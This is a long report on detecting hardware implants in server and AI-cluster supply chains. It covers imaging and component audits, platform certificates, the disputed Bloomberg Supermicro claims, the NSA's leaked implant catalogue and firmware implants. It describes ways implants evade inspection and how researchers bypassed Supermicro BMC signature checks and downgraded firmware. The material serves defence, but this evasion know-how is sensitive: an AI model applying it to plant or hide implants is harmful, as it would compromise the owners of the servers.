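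In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether photographs can reveal differences between a chip and its design. They used four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the chips' design files to represent implants. The other team photographed the chips, looked for places where the silicon didn't match the design, and found 37 of the 40 changes.

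The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of circuits. Electronics For You reports 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks that perform logical operations. That is only about one cell in 3,000, but at that rate a chip with 100 million cells would produce more than 30,000.

The method would be much harder to use on an AI accelerator. The team inspected an area of about two square millimetres, according to Nanotechnology World, whereas a large accelerator chip covers around 800 square millimetres and has features much finer than 28 nanometres. A buyer is also unlikely to have the chip's design files. Comparing two chips of the same model would avoid the need for those files, but would miss any change that is in both chips.

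The team published its images, and other researchers have since used them to look for changes that the comparison would miss. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines an attack that replaces one standard cell with another that looks almost the same but behaves differently. These researchers judged the cells only by their appearance in the published images, and note that the cells might still be distinguishable in better images. The detection rate could therefore be lower than 37 out of 40 against an attacker who knows which cells look alike.

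Tupe (2023) explains in *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips* that preparing a chip for the microscope involves mechanical and chemical treatment. This destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only a sample of chips, never the ones that go into service. A small sample will probably miss a rare implant. If three servers in 10,000 had an altered chip, a random sample of ten servers would include one with an altered chip about 0.3% of the time.

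## What does a component count catch?

An inspector who has no golden board can still check a board against its bill of materials, which lists every part that belongs on it, and its placement drawing, which shows where each part goes. This is a good way to find an added part, but it often misses a look-alike that someone has substituted for an original part.

### How the audit works

The documents have to match the exact revision of the board, because manufacturers move and replace parts between revisions. They also sell many similar boards. Supermicro alone offered about 600 server boards in 2016, according to River Loop Security (2018), a company that examines hardware for security flaws and tampering.

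Most positions on a board have a printed label, such as R12 for a resistor or U5 for a chip. The inspector works through the labels on the drawing and records the manufacturer and part number of whatever is at each one, then looks for parts the drawing doesn't show. Software that recognises parts in photographs can do some of this work. The result is a list of extra, missing and substituted parts, each of which needs an explanation.

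Joe FitzPatrick, who trains hardware security researchers, describes the scale of the job in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* A server motherboard has at least tens of parts with firmware, hundreds of active parts (chips that process signals) and thousands of passive ones, such as resistors and capacitors. FitzPatrick recommends this order of work:

1. Compare a complete inventory with the most detailed documents the manufacturer will supply.
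2. Ask the manufacturer about any unexpected module or loose wire, since factories sometimes solder on wires to repair a board. If the manufacturer can't account for it, analyse it before anything else.
3. Identify any extra part by its markings and measure its inputs and outputs while the server runs. Then remove it, copy any firmware it holds, open its package and compare it with a known good part.
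4. X-ray the whole board, compare the images with the layout drawings, and analyse any part that looks wrong in the same way.
5. Analyse the other parts, starting with those on slow serial connections, then unmarked parts, then larger and active ones.
6. Finish with the passive parts, perhaps in batches.

FitzPatrick insists that a thorough assessment can't skip the last step. Hudson's implant, which replaces a resistor, shows why. But that resistor is on the serial line between the BMC and its flash chip, so an inspector following this order should reach it in step 5, before the thousands of less exposed passive parts.

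An audit this thorough destroys the board and, by FitzPatrick's estimate, costs six or seven figures, so an owner could audit only a small sample. *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (D'Antoine, 2022) describes a real assessment in which each motherboard had about 76 parts that the team presumed to be active, and the network card had another 12. The team took about 950 X-ray images of each board, nearly half of them to show the communications ports in detail, and analysed every image twice. The X-ray inspectors each had 10 to 15 years of experience.

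### A worked example

In this invented example, an attacker has added a logic chip to a small management card and replaced one of its flash chips with a malicious look-alike. The inspector counts the parts of each type:

| Part | Number on the list | Number on the board | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash chips | 2 | 2 | None, but one is the look-alike |
| Logic chips | 6 | 7 | The attacker added one |
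| Voltage regulators, maker A | 3 | 1 | The factory ran short |
| Voltage regulators, maker B | 0 | 2 | The factory used an approved alternative |
| Capacitors | 40 | 39 | This model doesn't need one of them |
| Resistors | 30 | 30 | None |

Both columns add up to 81, so a count of the whole card would show nothing wrong. Counting by type raises four alarms, none of them for the flash chips, and only the one for the logic chips has a malicious cause.

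The inspector can clear the two regulator alarms with a list of approved alternatives, and the capacitor alarm with a drawing that shows which footprints (the solder pads for each part) should be empty on this model. The extra logic chip remains unexplained because the drawing shows no place for it.

To catch the look-alike flash chip, the inspector has to verify what each part is. Markings help, but a forger can copy them. *Modchips of the State* notes that even an X-ray wouldn't necessarily distinguish the fake FTDI serial chips from genuine ones. A careful forgery may therefore pass every check short of laboratory analysis.

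Differences at spare footprints are common, and a missing part is usually harmless. An added part deserves a close look because a spare footprint already has copper connections, which make it a convenient place for an implant. Bloomberg's illustration of the alleged Supermicro implant put it on an unused eight-pin footprint between the BMC and its flash chip, exactly where Hudson would have installed one.

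### Implants that don't change the count

An attacker can also put an implant inside the package of a listed part. Some packages legitimately contain several chips, and manufacturers sell the same flash package with different amounts of memory inside. D'Antoine warns that a top-down X-ray may not show an added chip, even with the package off the board. An X-ray from the side probably would, but the inspector would have to remove the package first.

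An attacker could also put a thin chip between a genuine chip and the board, which D'Antoine calls "the sandwich". An inspector would still count one part. Chipmakers can run connections vertically through a piece of silicon and solder a bare chip directly to a board, and the attacker could use both techniques.

These attacks may not be very expensive. D'Antoine cites estimates by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang that an implant connected by fine wires inside a package would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and one built as a bare chip would cost hundreds of thousands. An attacker who can afford a sophisticated operation against an AI cluster could probably afford either. A count is therefore most useful against a crudely added component, such as the chip that Elkins soldered into a firewall.

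Weighing a device is even cruder than counting its components. River Loop repeats an online commenter's story about a credit card company that weighed every device it received and found this wasn't enough. A silicon chip 1.5 millimetres square and half a millimetre thick weighs less than three milligrams, so ordinary variation in solder would easily hide it.

### The Supermicro board

D'Antoine worked on River Loop's examination of Supermicro motherboards after the Bloomberg report. The team had no schematic from Supermicro, so it had to work out what belonged on the boards. It removed the cases and internal shields, collected the datasheets it could find, and traced the copper connections with high-resolution scans and electrical probes. Where necessary, it rebuilt the list of connections between parts.

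The team could then look for connections that made no sense. For example, a part that linked an external serial connection to the storage controller would be suspicious, since those two normally have nothing to do with each other. The team paid particular attention to the management circuits and to anything that could read the server's memory directly. It used X-rays to check for parts buried between the board's layers, and compared the contents of the memory chips with firmware from its archives.

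D'Antoine found a component on a test point, a discrepancy that an audit should flag. It proved to be a passive inductor, which can't run code. The X-ray therefore probably rules out an implant, although IHP's experiments showed that a coil can hide a chip underneath it.

The team found no chip suspicious enough to open. River Loop warns that this kind of assurance for one board "cannot be transferred" to ten thousand others from the same production line. The warning applies mainly to interdiction, since seeding could put the same implant on every board.

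The team did not have Supermicro's parts list. With an up-to-date copy, they could have looked up the inductor in minutes. FitzPatrick gives several innocent reasons why a board may not match its documents. The manufacturer may have corrected a design mistake, switched to an interchangeable chip, or bought a compatible part because prices had changed, or someone may have failed to update the documents. If none of these explains the difference, the next thing to rule out is a counterfeit part used to save money.

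### Why buyers lack the documents

Manufacturers treat board designs as trade secrets. *Modchips of the State* quotes a letter in which Supermicro's chief executive told customers that no single employee, team or contractor had unrestricted access to a complete motherboard design. Supermicro presented this as a defence against tampering, and it may well be one, but it also means that an ordinary customer is unlikely to see the full design.

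The manufacturer's own list may also be incomplete. River Loop explains that manufacturers often buy subassemblies from other companies, and that parts change with cost and availability. A list made when the engineers finished the design may therefore differ from what the factory fitted a year later.

FitzPatrick says that a volume customer's leverage matters most for the inventory. A company that buys thousands of servers could make the sale conditional on receiving the placement drawing and parts list for each revision, the approved alternative parts, and a notice whenever the factory changes a part, with the serial numbers of the boards affected. It should get these from the company that designed the board if it can, because a corrupt factory could add its implant to its own list.

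The customer also needs the right to act on what it finds. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends a contract clause that lets the customer treat any machine that fails its acceptance test as defective and return it. The NSA's test is electronic, but a customer could write the same clause for a physical audit.

### Hardware bills of materials

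Governments have started to encourage sellers to share parts lists. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) sets out a voluntary common format. A list in this format identifies each part, its manufacturer and where it was made. An assembly from another company, such as a power supply, has its own list nested inside the main one.

The format suits purchasing decisions better than finding implants. CISA's examples include checking for suppliers that use forced labour, finding products affected by a factory shutdown in Shenzhen, and identifying suppliers under US restrictions. The format has fields for the quantity of each part and for the share of a part that comes from each of several suppliers, but CISA recommends both only for studying availability. A seller who filled in only the fields recommended for security could therefore leave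 out the quantities that an inspector needs for a count.

A buyer can ask for those fields anyway, since the format is flexible. The buyer should also ask for a new list when the product changes, because each list describes the product at the time of sale. Even a complete list is only the seller's account of what should be in the server, so an independent check requires somebody to open the server and compare the list with the parts.

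### Signed component records

Some servers come with a signed parts list called a platform certificate. The certificate ties the list to a particular machine through a security chip such as the TPM, and can include each component's manufacturer, model and serial number. A reseller who adds memory or a network card can record the change in a second certificate, called a delta certificate. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops the TPM specification, maintains the platform certificate standard, and the current version dates from January 2026.

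The NSA recommends that buyers require these certificates in their contracts and check them when the machines arrive. Its 2023 guide says that most server manufacturers already offered them, some only as an optional extra. *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) lists services from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel.

Dell's Secured Component Verification is an example of this check. After Dell builds a server, a program running on it collects details of the installed components. Dell signs the list and stores it in the server's BMC. After delivery, the customer runs a similar program, which makes a new list and compares it with the signed one. This should catch a network card swapped in transit, provided that the new card reports its identity accurately.

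The signature protects only the factory's list. The list made on delivery comes from the server, so malicious firmware could copy the expected serial numbers into it. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review that Dell commissioned, confirms that much of the inventory data comes through the BMC. Dell's program reduces the risk by first making the BMC prove its identity with a secret key. But at the time of the review, only the BMC and the TPM could do this, because most makers of other components had not provided a strong method.

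NCC Group considered the service a significant step against interdiction. The review didn't cover an attack on Dell's factory or on the components before they reached it. If an implant was already in the server when Dell made the signed list, the two lists would match.

HPE's verification tool can run on a server started from a trusted disk image with no network connection, which rules out interference from the installed operating system. This is still not an outside check, because the server's own firmware starts the tool and supplies some of its results.

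Newer components can sign a statement of their identity. HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* describes how the company's recent BMCs use this to authenticate add-in cards. A fake card would need a genuine card's secret key to pass, so this is much better evidence than a serial number. But an owner who only reads the BMC's result still has to trust the BMC. Sending the card a fresh challenge and checking its signed reply on another computer would be safer.

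All of these electronic records also leave out most of the board. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* covers components such as the motherboard, disk and memory, and excludes anything a customer can't verify electronically. Neither a resistor nor an implant that replaces one has a serial number to report, so a server with Hudson's implant could pass every check of this kind.

An inspector can still use a platform certificate by opening the server and comparing the certificate's signed serial numbers with the labels on the memory modules, disks and cards. The server's firmware can't interfere with that comparison. However, an attacker could copy a label, and the thousands of parts soldered to the boards would need a separate audit.

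## Have these methods found implants in servers?

These methods have very rarely found implants in servers, judging by publicly known cases. Investigators have recovered malicious firmware from servers' management controllers, and a comparison of circuit boards exposed an added chip in a counterfeit network switch. But as of December 2026, nobody seems to have found a working spy chip in a server and shown it publicly. A news organisation made the most famous claim of such a find but has never produced the chip.

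### What did Bloomberg claim?

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that China's military had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during their manufacture in China. *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018) summarises the claims. The chips reportedly looked like signal conditioning couplers, an ordinary small component, and let spies alter a server's operating system and control it remotely. Security testers supposedly discovered them while examining servers from Elemental, a video-compression firm that Amazon was about to buy. According to Bloomberg, Apple then found some in 2015, and Amazon found more in its data centres in China.

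The trade publication DCD describes the alleged chips as the size of a grain of rice, and Rash (2018), in *A Chip Off the Old Computer*, reports that about 30 organisations bought the boards. In some newer boards, the chip was supposedly inside the board rather than on its surface, according to a ServeTheHome summary in ePanorama's *Supply Chain Security is the Whole Enchilada, But Who’s Willing to Pay* (2018). A camera would miss a chip there.

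Bloomberg based the story on 17 unnamed sources, including six current and former national security officials, two people at Amazon's cloud business and three at Apple. Fortune (2018) quotes Bloomberg's defence of the story, which said the sources had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks" but does not make clear how many of them had seen a chip.

### The denials

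Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied the story, the first two in unusual detail. In AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, Amazon's security chief wrote that the company had commissioned only one outside security assessment of Elemental, and that the assessment found no modified hardware. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. It also said it was under no gag order, which would have been the simplest explanation for its denial. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory.

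These statements are good evidence that the companies had not found any chips, because such specific lies would have been very risky. They are weaker evidence that there were no chips. Apple described inspecting new servers for vulnerabilities and updating their firmware, neither of which would reliably reveal an interposer on the flash lines.

US officials also rejected the story. Supermicro (2021) quotes the heads of the Department of Homeland Security and of national intelligence saying they had seen no evidence for it, and the NSA saying it was "befuddled".

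### The missing chip

Nobody has published a photograph of one of the chips. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg had interviewed, wrote on Securing Hardware that the article's pictures were undoubtedly mock-ups. They showed a radio component that would look out of place on a server motherboard. According to ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*, Joe Grand, another expert in the article, said afterwards that he had seen no proof of the attack.

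A real chip would also have given investigators a way to trace its origin. ServeTheHome's *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories* explains that specialist laboratories can open a chip and identify the factory that made it from its structure. Investigators could then ask the factory who ordered the chip and where it went. Bloomberg's account includes no such result.

Experts also disagree about whether the chip could have existed. ServeTheHome doubts that anyone could have fitted the processor, memory and networking that Bloomberg described into so small a package in 2014. It argues that only a few chip factories might have managed it, none of them in mainland China. FitzPatrick agrees that a complete computer of that size is far-fetched, but thinks a tiny part that subverts the rest of the server is feasible. Hudson's later demonstration of an implant on the flash lines supports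 that view. The technical objections therefore weaken Bloomberg's description of the chip more than the general idea of a chip implant.

In a follow-up article that month, Bloomberg described another implant, inside a network connector. Wood thinks someone probably mistook the connector's normal signal-conditioning parts for an implant.

Some academic papers on circuit-board security have since retold Bloomberg's claims as fact. They add no evidence that the attack happened.

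### What did Supermicro's audit cover?

Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its motherboards. In a letter to customers on 11 December 2018, it said the firm had tested a representative sample and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" (Supermicro, 2018). The sample included the type of board in Bloomberg's pictures, boards that the companies in the article had bought, and more recent boards.

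Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cites a person familiar with the work who identified the firm as Nardello & Co. This person said the firm also examined software and design files and found no unauthorised components or outgoing signals. Checking the design files was sensible because it could reveal an implant added at the design stage.

Neither account gives the number of boards or says whether the firm X-rayed them. Supermicro's letter mentions boards that the companies had purchased, while Menn's source mentions versions sold to Apple and Amazon, which could mean other boards of the same model. The difference matters because if attackers had altered only the boards bound for certain customers, other boards of that model would be clean.

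Sample size also matters. If one board in 100 had an implant, even a flawless examination of 50 randomly chosen boards would find none about 60% of the time. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence against implants on every board, but much weaker evidence against implants on a few.

### The 2021 follow-up

Bloomberg published another article on the subject in February 2021. According to DCD's summary, it alleged that in 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending network data to China, that something similar happened at Intel in 2014, and that the FBI started monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012.

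This time some of the sources gave their names. The technology blog Pixel Envy (2021) quotes one of them, Mike Janke, co-founder of the investment firm DataTribe. Janke said that in early 2018 the FBI briefed two security companies he advised, and that they then used "advanced hardware forensics" on tampered Supermicro boards and confirmed the added chips. If that is true, board inspection has found implants in servers. But Janke was repeating what the companies had told him, and they were not allowed to discuss the work publicly, so outsiders cannot check what they examined or how.

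*Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who thought such a big story needed better than "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Hackett also notes that Bloomberg did not try to strengthen its earlier claims about Apple and Amazon, though it never retracted them. The NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm that the new incident had occurred.

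The article did persuade one prominent sceptic, Bruce Schneier. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier on Security, 2018), he had argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of motherboards, a photograph would have appeared by then. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2021), he wrote, "I seem to have been wrong." His original argument has grown stronger since, because several more years have passed without a photograph. The story remains unproven, and its claims about Apple and Amazon look doubtful.

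### The NSA's implants

The evidence that the NSA has put implants in equipment on its way to customers is much better, because it comes from the agency's own documents. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article by an NSA department chief in a leaked internal newsletter, describes how staff installed "beacon implants" in intercepted servers and routers. One device went to Syria's state telecommunications company. After several months it connected to the NSA, which used it to reach the country's mobile phone network and collect call records.

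The NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), a leaked catalogue of spying tools, includes several for servers. One of them, IRONCHEF, was for an HP ProLiant model and combined malicious BIOS code with a hardware implant that had a radio link. The code and the implant communicated over I2C, a slow serial connection that many chips on a board share. If someone removed the agency's spying software from the server, the agency could use IRONCHEF to find out why and reinstall it.

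DEITYBOUNCE was a modified BIOS for four Dell PowerEdge models and needed no added hardware. Someone with no technical training could install it with a USB stick during interdiction.

GODSURGE ran on a hardware implant called FLUXBABBITT, which fitted two of the same Dell models.

An external read-out should have found DEITYBOUNCE. It would probably also have found IRONCHEF's BIOS code, which might have led an inspector to the added hardware. GODSURGE ran on an added part, so finding it could have required inspecting the board.

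The catalogue lists DEITYBOUNCE and GODSURGE as deployed, but IRONCHEF only as ready for immediate delivery. The newsletter does not specify whether its beacons were chips or code. The documents therefore indicate that the NSA used at least one hardware implant in servers, but they do not identify a server that had one. When the security company LevelBlue wrote about defences against the catalogue's hardware implants, nobody had come forward with physical evidence of one on a system.

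China's agencies may have similar programmes. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* concludes from classified US documents that the danger of China compromising hardware supply chains is "very real", but calls the Bloomberg story highly disputed.

### Firmware implants that researchers recovered

The clearest case of an implant in real servers is iLOBleed, the malicious firmware in HP's management controllers that faked its own removal. Amnpardaz, the Iranian security firm that found it, first saw it in use in 2020 and saw it only in Iran, according to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*. HPE (2022) said that the flaw behind iLOBleed affected the iLO 4 controller and that it had patched the flaw in 2017.

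The attackers used iLOBleed to wipe an infected server's disks repeatedly, which probably led to its discovery. According to The Record, Amnpardaz called this "a blatant mistake" because destroying data made such costly malware more likely to be noticed. Amnpardaz later published checksums of the infected firmware. An owner who had copied the flash and compared it with HP's firmware could have found the implant earlier, but there is no sign that anyone did.

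Researchers have also recovered implants from UEFI firmware, mostly on ordinary computers. ESET reported LoJax in 2018, after finding the attackers' tools for reading and rewriting flash on infected systems. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported MosaicRegressor in 2020 and MoonBounce in 2022, after detecting both with a firmware scanner that runs on the computer it checks.

These finds show that an internal scan can detect real attackers' implants. But the sample is biased, because an implant that forged the scanner's copy of the firmware would not appear in Kaspersky's results. The lack of such cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Reading the flash chips externally could reveal these implants, but few people do this on machines that seem healthy.

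### Counterfeit switches and hidden trackers

The best public success of board comparison was F-Secure's 2020 examination of counterfeit Cisco switches. Their owner became suspicious when the switches stopped working after a software update. But the added component was there to help sell fakes, not to spy. FitzPatrick writes on Securing Hardware that nearly every published picture of a hardware implant really shows a device for getting past counterfeit checks.

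Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers with advanced AI chips, to catch people diverting them to China. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case some were inside the servers. One source said they had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing the trackers.

A tracker reveals where a server is but gives nobody access to its data or control over it, so it is not an implant in the full sense. The report's sources were also anonymous. Still, the report suggests that governments already intercept AI servers and hide devices in them, and that recipients with a strong reason to look can find some of those devices by opening the case.

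| Case | Physical or digital evidence | How strong is the case? | How did it come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on Supermicro boards | None published | Weak: anonymous and second-hand accounts, with detailed denials | Supposedly by inspecting boards |
| NSA implants for servers | Leaked documents, but no recovered hardware | Strong: the agency's own catalogue gives a hardware implant for servers as deployed | A leak |
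| iLOBleed | Infected firmware | Strong | Probably the wiping of disks |
| LoJax, MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce | Infected firmware | Strong, but mostly not in servers | Software on the infected machines |
| Counterfeit Cisco switches | Boards, photographs and signal recordings | Strong, but for profit and not in servers | A failed update, then board comparison |
| Trackers in AI servers | Pictures that a source described | Moderate: anonymous sources | Resellers opened the servers |

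After Bloomberg's first report, FitzPatrick wrote that "we've never actually seen deployed hardware backdoors in servers". Nobody seems to have shown one in public since, although the NSA's catalogue lists one as deployed. Of the devices people have reportedly found in servers, the trackers come closest, but they are not backdoors.

### What does the small number of finds show?

The lack of public hardware finds is strong evidence against kinds of attack that would have led to many finds if they were happening, but almost no evidence against those that would have led to few.

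Many people could have noticed a chip on a large share of one company's boards. Owners resell old servers, repair shops open them, and researchers buy them to take apart. The chips would also have to communicate with someone, and FitzPatrick could think of no way to stop people noticing if ten million altered motherboards all contacted the same server. In October 2018, Wood expected any evidence to appear very soon because so many people were suddenly examining their servers. River Loop looked and found only a harmless inductor.

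The scale of an attack strongly affects how often the public would hear of an implant, as some invented figures show. Suppose that inspectors thoroughly examine 1,000 randomly chosen server boards a year, that they recognise half of the implants they encounter, and that one finder in ten publishes. If 1% of boards had an implant, the public would hear of one every two years on average, and there would be only about a 2% chance of eight years passing without a report. If the attacker had instead intercepted 50 servers out of ten million and added implants to them, the public would hear of one about every 4,000 years.

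The real number of thorough examinations could be well below 1,000. FitzPatrick advised most owners not to pay for one, and Wood recommended against a detailed forensic search unless a server showed symptoms. This advice is reasonable for an ordinary company, but it keeps the sample small.

People who find implants also have reasons to stay silent. A company may fear for its reputation, and a government may prefer to watch the attacker. DCD reports Bloomberg's claim that US officials left many suspect servers in place so that China would not learn of the investigation. This argument needs some care, because secrecy can be used to explain any lack of evidence. Silence is plausible for a handful of servers held by governments, but much less so for thousands of servers held by dozens of companies.

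A lack of reported discoveries does not rule out implants, because a skilled agency that chooses its targets carefully can evidently go unnoticed for years. The NSA was intercepting shipments by 2010 at the latest, yet outsiders learned of it from leaked documents, not from finding a device. Thinkst's *If the NSA has been hacking everything, how has nobody seen them* (2015) notes that even the term "interdiction" was relatively unheard of before the leaks.

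Another reason for the lack of hardware finds may be that hardware implants are rare. FitzPatrick points out that attackers have plenty of ways in through software, which need no manufacturing and leave no physical object behind. Most confirmed cases involve firmware, which fits this explanation. But that would probably be true even if hardware implants were not rare, because scanners can check the firmware of millions of machines while almost nobody X-rays a server. Separating the two explanations would require inspecting a large random sample of boards and publishing all the results, including the clean ones. There seems to be no public study of that kind.

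## Is inspection still needed if servers run only signed firmware?

Inspection is still needed, but a server with working signed boot needs much less of it. Harrison and colleagues make the most detailed case for relying on signatures in their 2025 USENIX Security survey. They argue that cryptographic checks could have prevented most known attacks on circuit boards, and that research on new inspection methods has often targeted attacks that designers can already stop.

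This argument holds for servers whose checks work. On several recent server boards, the checks didn't.

### Signed boot and attestation

With signed boot, the manufacturer hashes its firmware and signs the hash with a private key. The server's chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of that key, in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the chip starts, it hashes the firmware, checks the signature against that hash, and runs the firmware only if they match. That firmware can then check the next program in the same way.

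Attestation lets the owner see which firmware is present. A security chip signs the firmware's hash together with a random number the owner has just sent, so nobody can replay an old answer.

### Why start with signatures?

Harrison and colleagues distinguish tampering with a board from tampering with a chip. An attacker who tampers with a board can only observe or change the signals that enter and leave its chips. Altering a chip is much harder, so a designer can treat the inside of each chip as safe and distrust everything that crosses the board. If two chips can both run cryptographic programs, they can prove their identities to each other, encrypt the data between them and detect any change to it.

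If servers run only signed firmware, the size of an implant no longer matters. A camera may miss a part buried between the layers of a board, but any firmware the part has altered will still fail a signature check.

Physical inspection does not guarantee that an implant will be found. To estimate how likely a test is to find one, an inspector needs to know the smallest disturbance an implant can cause on the board, how sensitive the test is, and how much clean boards vary. Harrison and colleagues found few papers that measure the first two, and no comprehensive study of the third. Researchers usually report which test cases their method caught, but each team picks its own cases, so the results are hard to compare. This is true of the small trials of imaging and impedance testing.

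Manufacturers need signatures anyway to stop attacks over the network, and ordinary commercial chips support them. Signatures also protect the server every time it starts, whereas an inspection checks it only once. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise designers to apply signatures and authentication first, and to use inspection for whatever those can't protect or as a second layer of defence.

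This advice is for people who design boards. A buyer can choose a server with good signature checks but can't add the checks to a server that lacks them, so inspection is the only option for many existing servers.

### The review of over fifty attacks

Harrison and colleagues tested their argument on more than fifty real and proposed attacks. They sorted the underlying weaknesses into six classes according to what the designers had failed to do:

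| Class | What the designers failed to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify stored code or data | Hudson's implant changes BMC firmware on its way from the flash |
| 2 | Encrypt secrets that leave a chip | An attacker reads disk-encryption keys from the wires between the TPM and the processor |
| 3 | Authenticate another component | An attacker resets the TPM separately from the processor and gives it false measurements |
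| 4 | Check data for changes as it enters a chip | An interposer replaces the TPM's random numbers with ones the attacker knows |
| 5 | Restrict untrusted devices | Elkins's implant types commands into an unprotected console |
| 6 | Nothing, because cryptography can't help | Added parts switch off a cooling fan |

Most of the attacks, including several from the NSA's catalogue, used weaknesses in the first five classes. For example, one NSA implant installed malicious code through a debug port on a server's motherboard, which the manufacturer can permanently disable on most processors.

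The best evidence that good design can stop determined attackers comes from Microsoft's game consoles. Owners had unlimited physical access and a strong motive, since a small added chip could let them play pirated games. On the original Xbox, a secret key crossed the board unencrypted because Microsoft assumed amateurs couldn't record such a fast connection. The Xbox 360 compared hashes one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, so attackers could find the right hash within a day by timing the rejections. Others sent a very short reset pulse during the comparison, which made the processor accept altered code. Microsoft fixed these faults in later versions of the 360, and Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful board attack on the final version or on its successor, the Xbox One.

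However, Microsoft took two generations of console to achieve this, with many hobbyists exposing each mistake. Server boards probably get much less such testing.

The review also gives less information about well-defended servers than the number fifty suggests. Most of the systems had little or no protection against board tampering, so attackers could use easy methods. The only systems in the review whose designers had tried and failed to stop board attacks with cryptography were the two older consoles and some small microcontrollers. The review therefore doesn't show what a capable attacker would do once basic protection was in place.

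Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., whose news arm published the disputed 2018 report about Supermicro motherboards. The paper examines Hudson's and Elkins's implants because the report gives too little detail to analyse the alleged chip. It lists the BMC described in the report as a system that attackers compromised, and doesn't mention the denials by Apple, Amazon and Supermicro. The case for signatures doesn't depend on whether the report was true, but the paper shouldn't count as independent support for the report.

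### What signatures can't protect

Harrison and colleagues concede that voltage regulators, push-buttons and simple logic circuits can't run cryptographic programs, so a processor can't authenticate them. In one experiment, researchers added a resistor, a capacitor and a transistor to a fan controller. After the circuit had run for a while, the added parts grounded one of the controller's inputs and the fan stopped. A similar change to an AI server's cooling or power supply could disable the machine without altering any firmware.

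Other kinds of sabotage don't involve data either. A dishonest factory could make a copper track too thin, so that the current gradually destroys it. A microphone or location beacon can draw power from the board without communicating with any of its chips. US authorities reportedly hid trackers in AI servers, and every signature check could have missed them for this reason.

Authentication also can't reveal changes that a factory makes to resistors or copper tracks, so an inspector needs a golden board to find those.

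The argument also assumes that nobody has altered the chips. Even where chip tampering is a realistic threat, Harrison and colleagues favour using signatures alongside separate checks of the chips, because an attacker who can no longer succeed by changing the board must try to change a chip instead, which is much harder.

The survey understates another gap, which is that a manufacturer can't sign a BMC's writable area because its contents differ on every server. On Supermicro's X12STW-F board, for instance, the firmware's table marks the settings region as unsigned. Hudson's demonstration put its script in the writable area, so signing only the manufacturer's code would not have stopped it. The BMC would also have to authenticate that area with its own secret key, or refuse to run anything stored there.

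Similarly, a processor can in principle encrypt the data it sends to working memory and detect any change when the data comes back. But interposers that researchers built in 2025 defeated the memory protection in current Intel and AMD servers.

### How signature checks have failed in servers

A signature check can be flawed, as it was on Supermicro's BMCs. The BMC read the table of regions to hash from the update itself, so an attacker with administrator access to the BMC could make it accept altered firmware.

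Supermicro's first fix for the X12STW-F limited where regions could be and which could count as signed. According to Ivanov, Binarly's researchers got around it by putting a second table in front of the original, with a single entry that covered all the genuine code, and then writing their own code where the bootloader belonged. The next fix required the table to be at a fixed address but removed the earlier limits, and the researchers bypassed that too.

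The BMC on the X13SEM-F board, which Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust, verified only its bootloader at start-up. It therefore ran the researchers' altered kernel, which a start-up check should have caught even after a bad update. An inspector with an external programmer would have found the change, because the kernel region would not have matched the golden image. CISA's entry in the public vulnerability record lists no known exploitation of the flaw.

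The January 2026 fixes appear to work. Ivanov reports that they also stop an attacker from installing older firmware, because the new check rejects the address where older versions keep their kernel. But Supermicro didn't change its signing keys, so the old versions still have valid signatures. On the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controls the BMC could skip it.

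An attacker with an external programmer could bypass the update process and write an old signed version straight to the flash chip. It would run unless the BMC also checked the version at start-up. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* lists rollback prevention, which is meant to block old versions, as part of the company's root of trust. Yet in 2025 the researchers could downgrade the X13SEM-F from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. An external copy of the flash would reveal an old version even if the BMC reported a newer one.

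**Unsafe keys** can make a signature worthless even when the check works correctly. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* (2024) reports that several Supermicro servers relied on a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". A year later, the newest X13SEM-F firmware still had the problem. Private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first firmware a processor runs, have also leaked from computer makers such as MSI. They are hard to replace because the manufacturer permanently fuses a hash of the key into each machine. Binarly (2025) still found leaked keys in firmware released that year.

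Malicious firmware signed with such a key would pass signed boot but differ from the manufacturer's published file, so comparing an external copy of the flash chip with that file would reveal it. The inspector must get the published file from a trusted source, because a valid signature no longer proves that the file is genuine.

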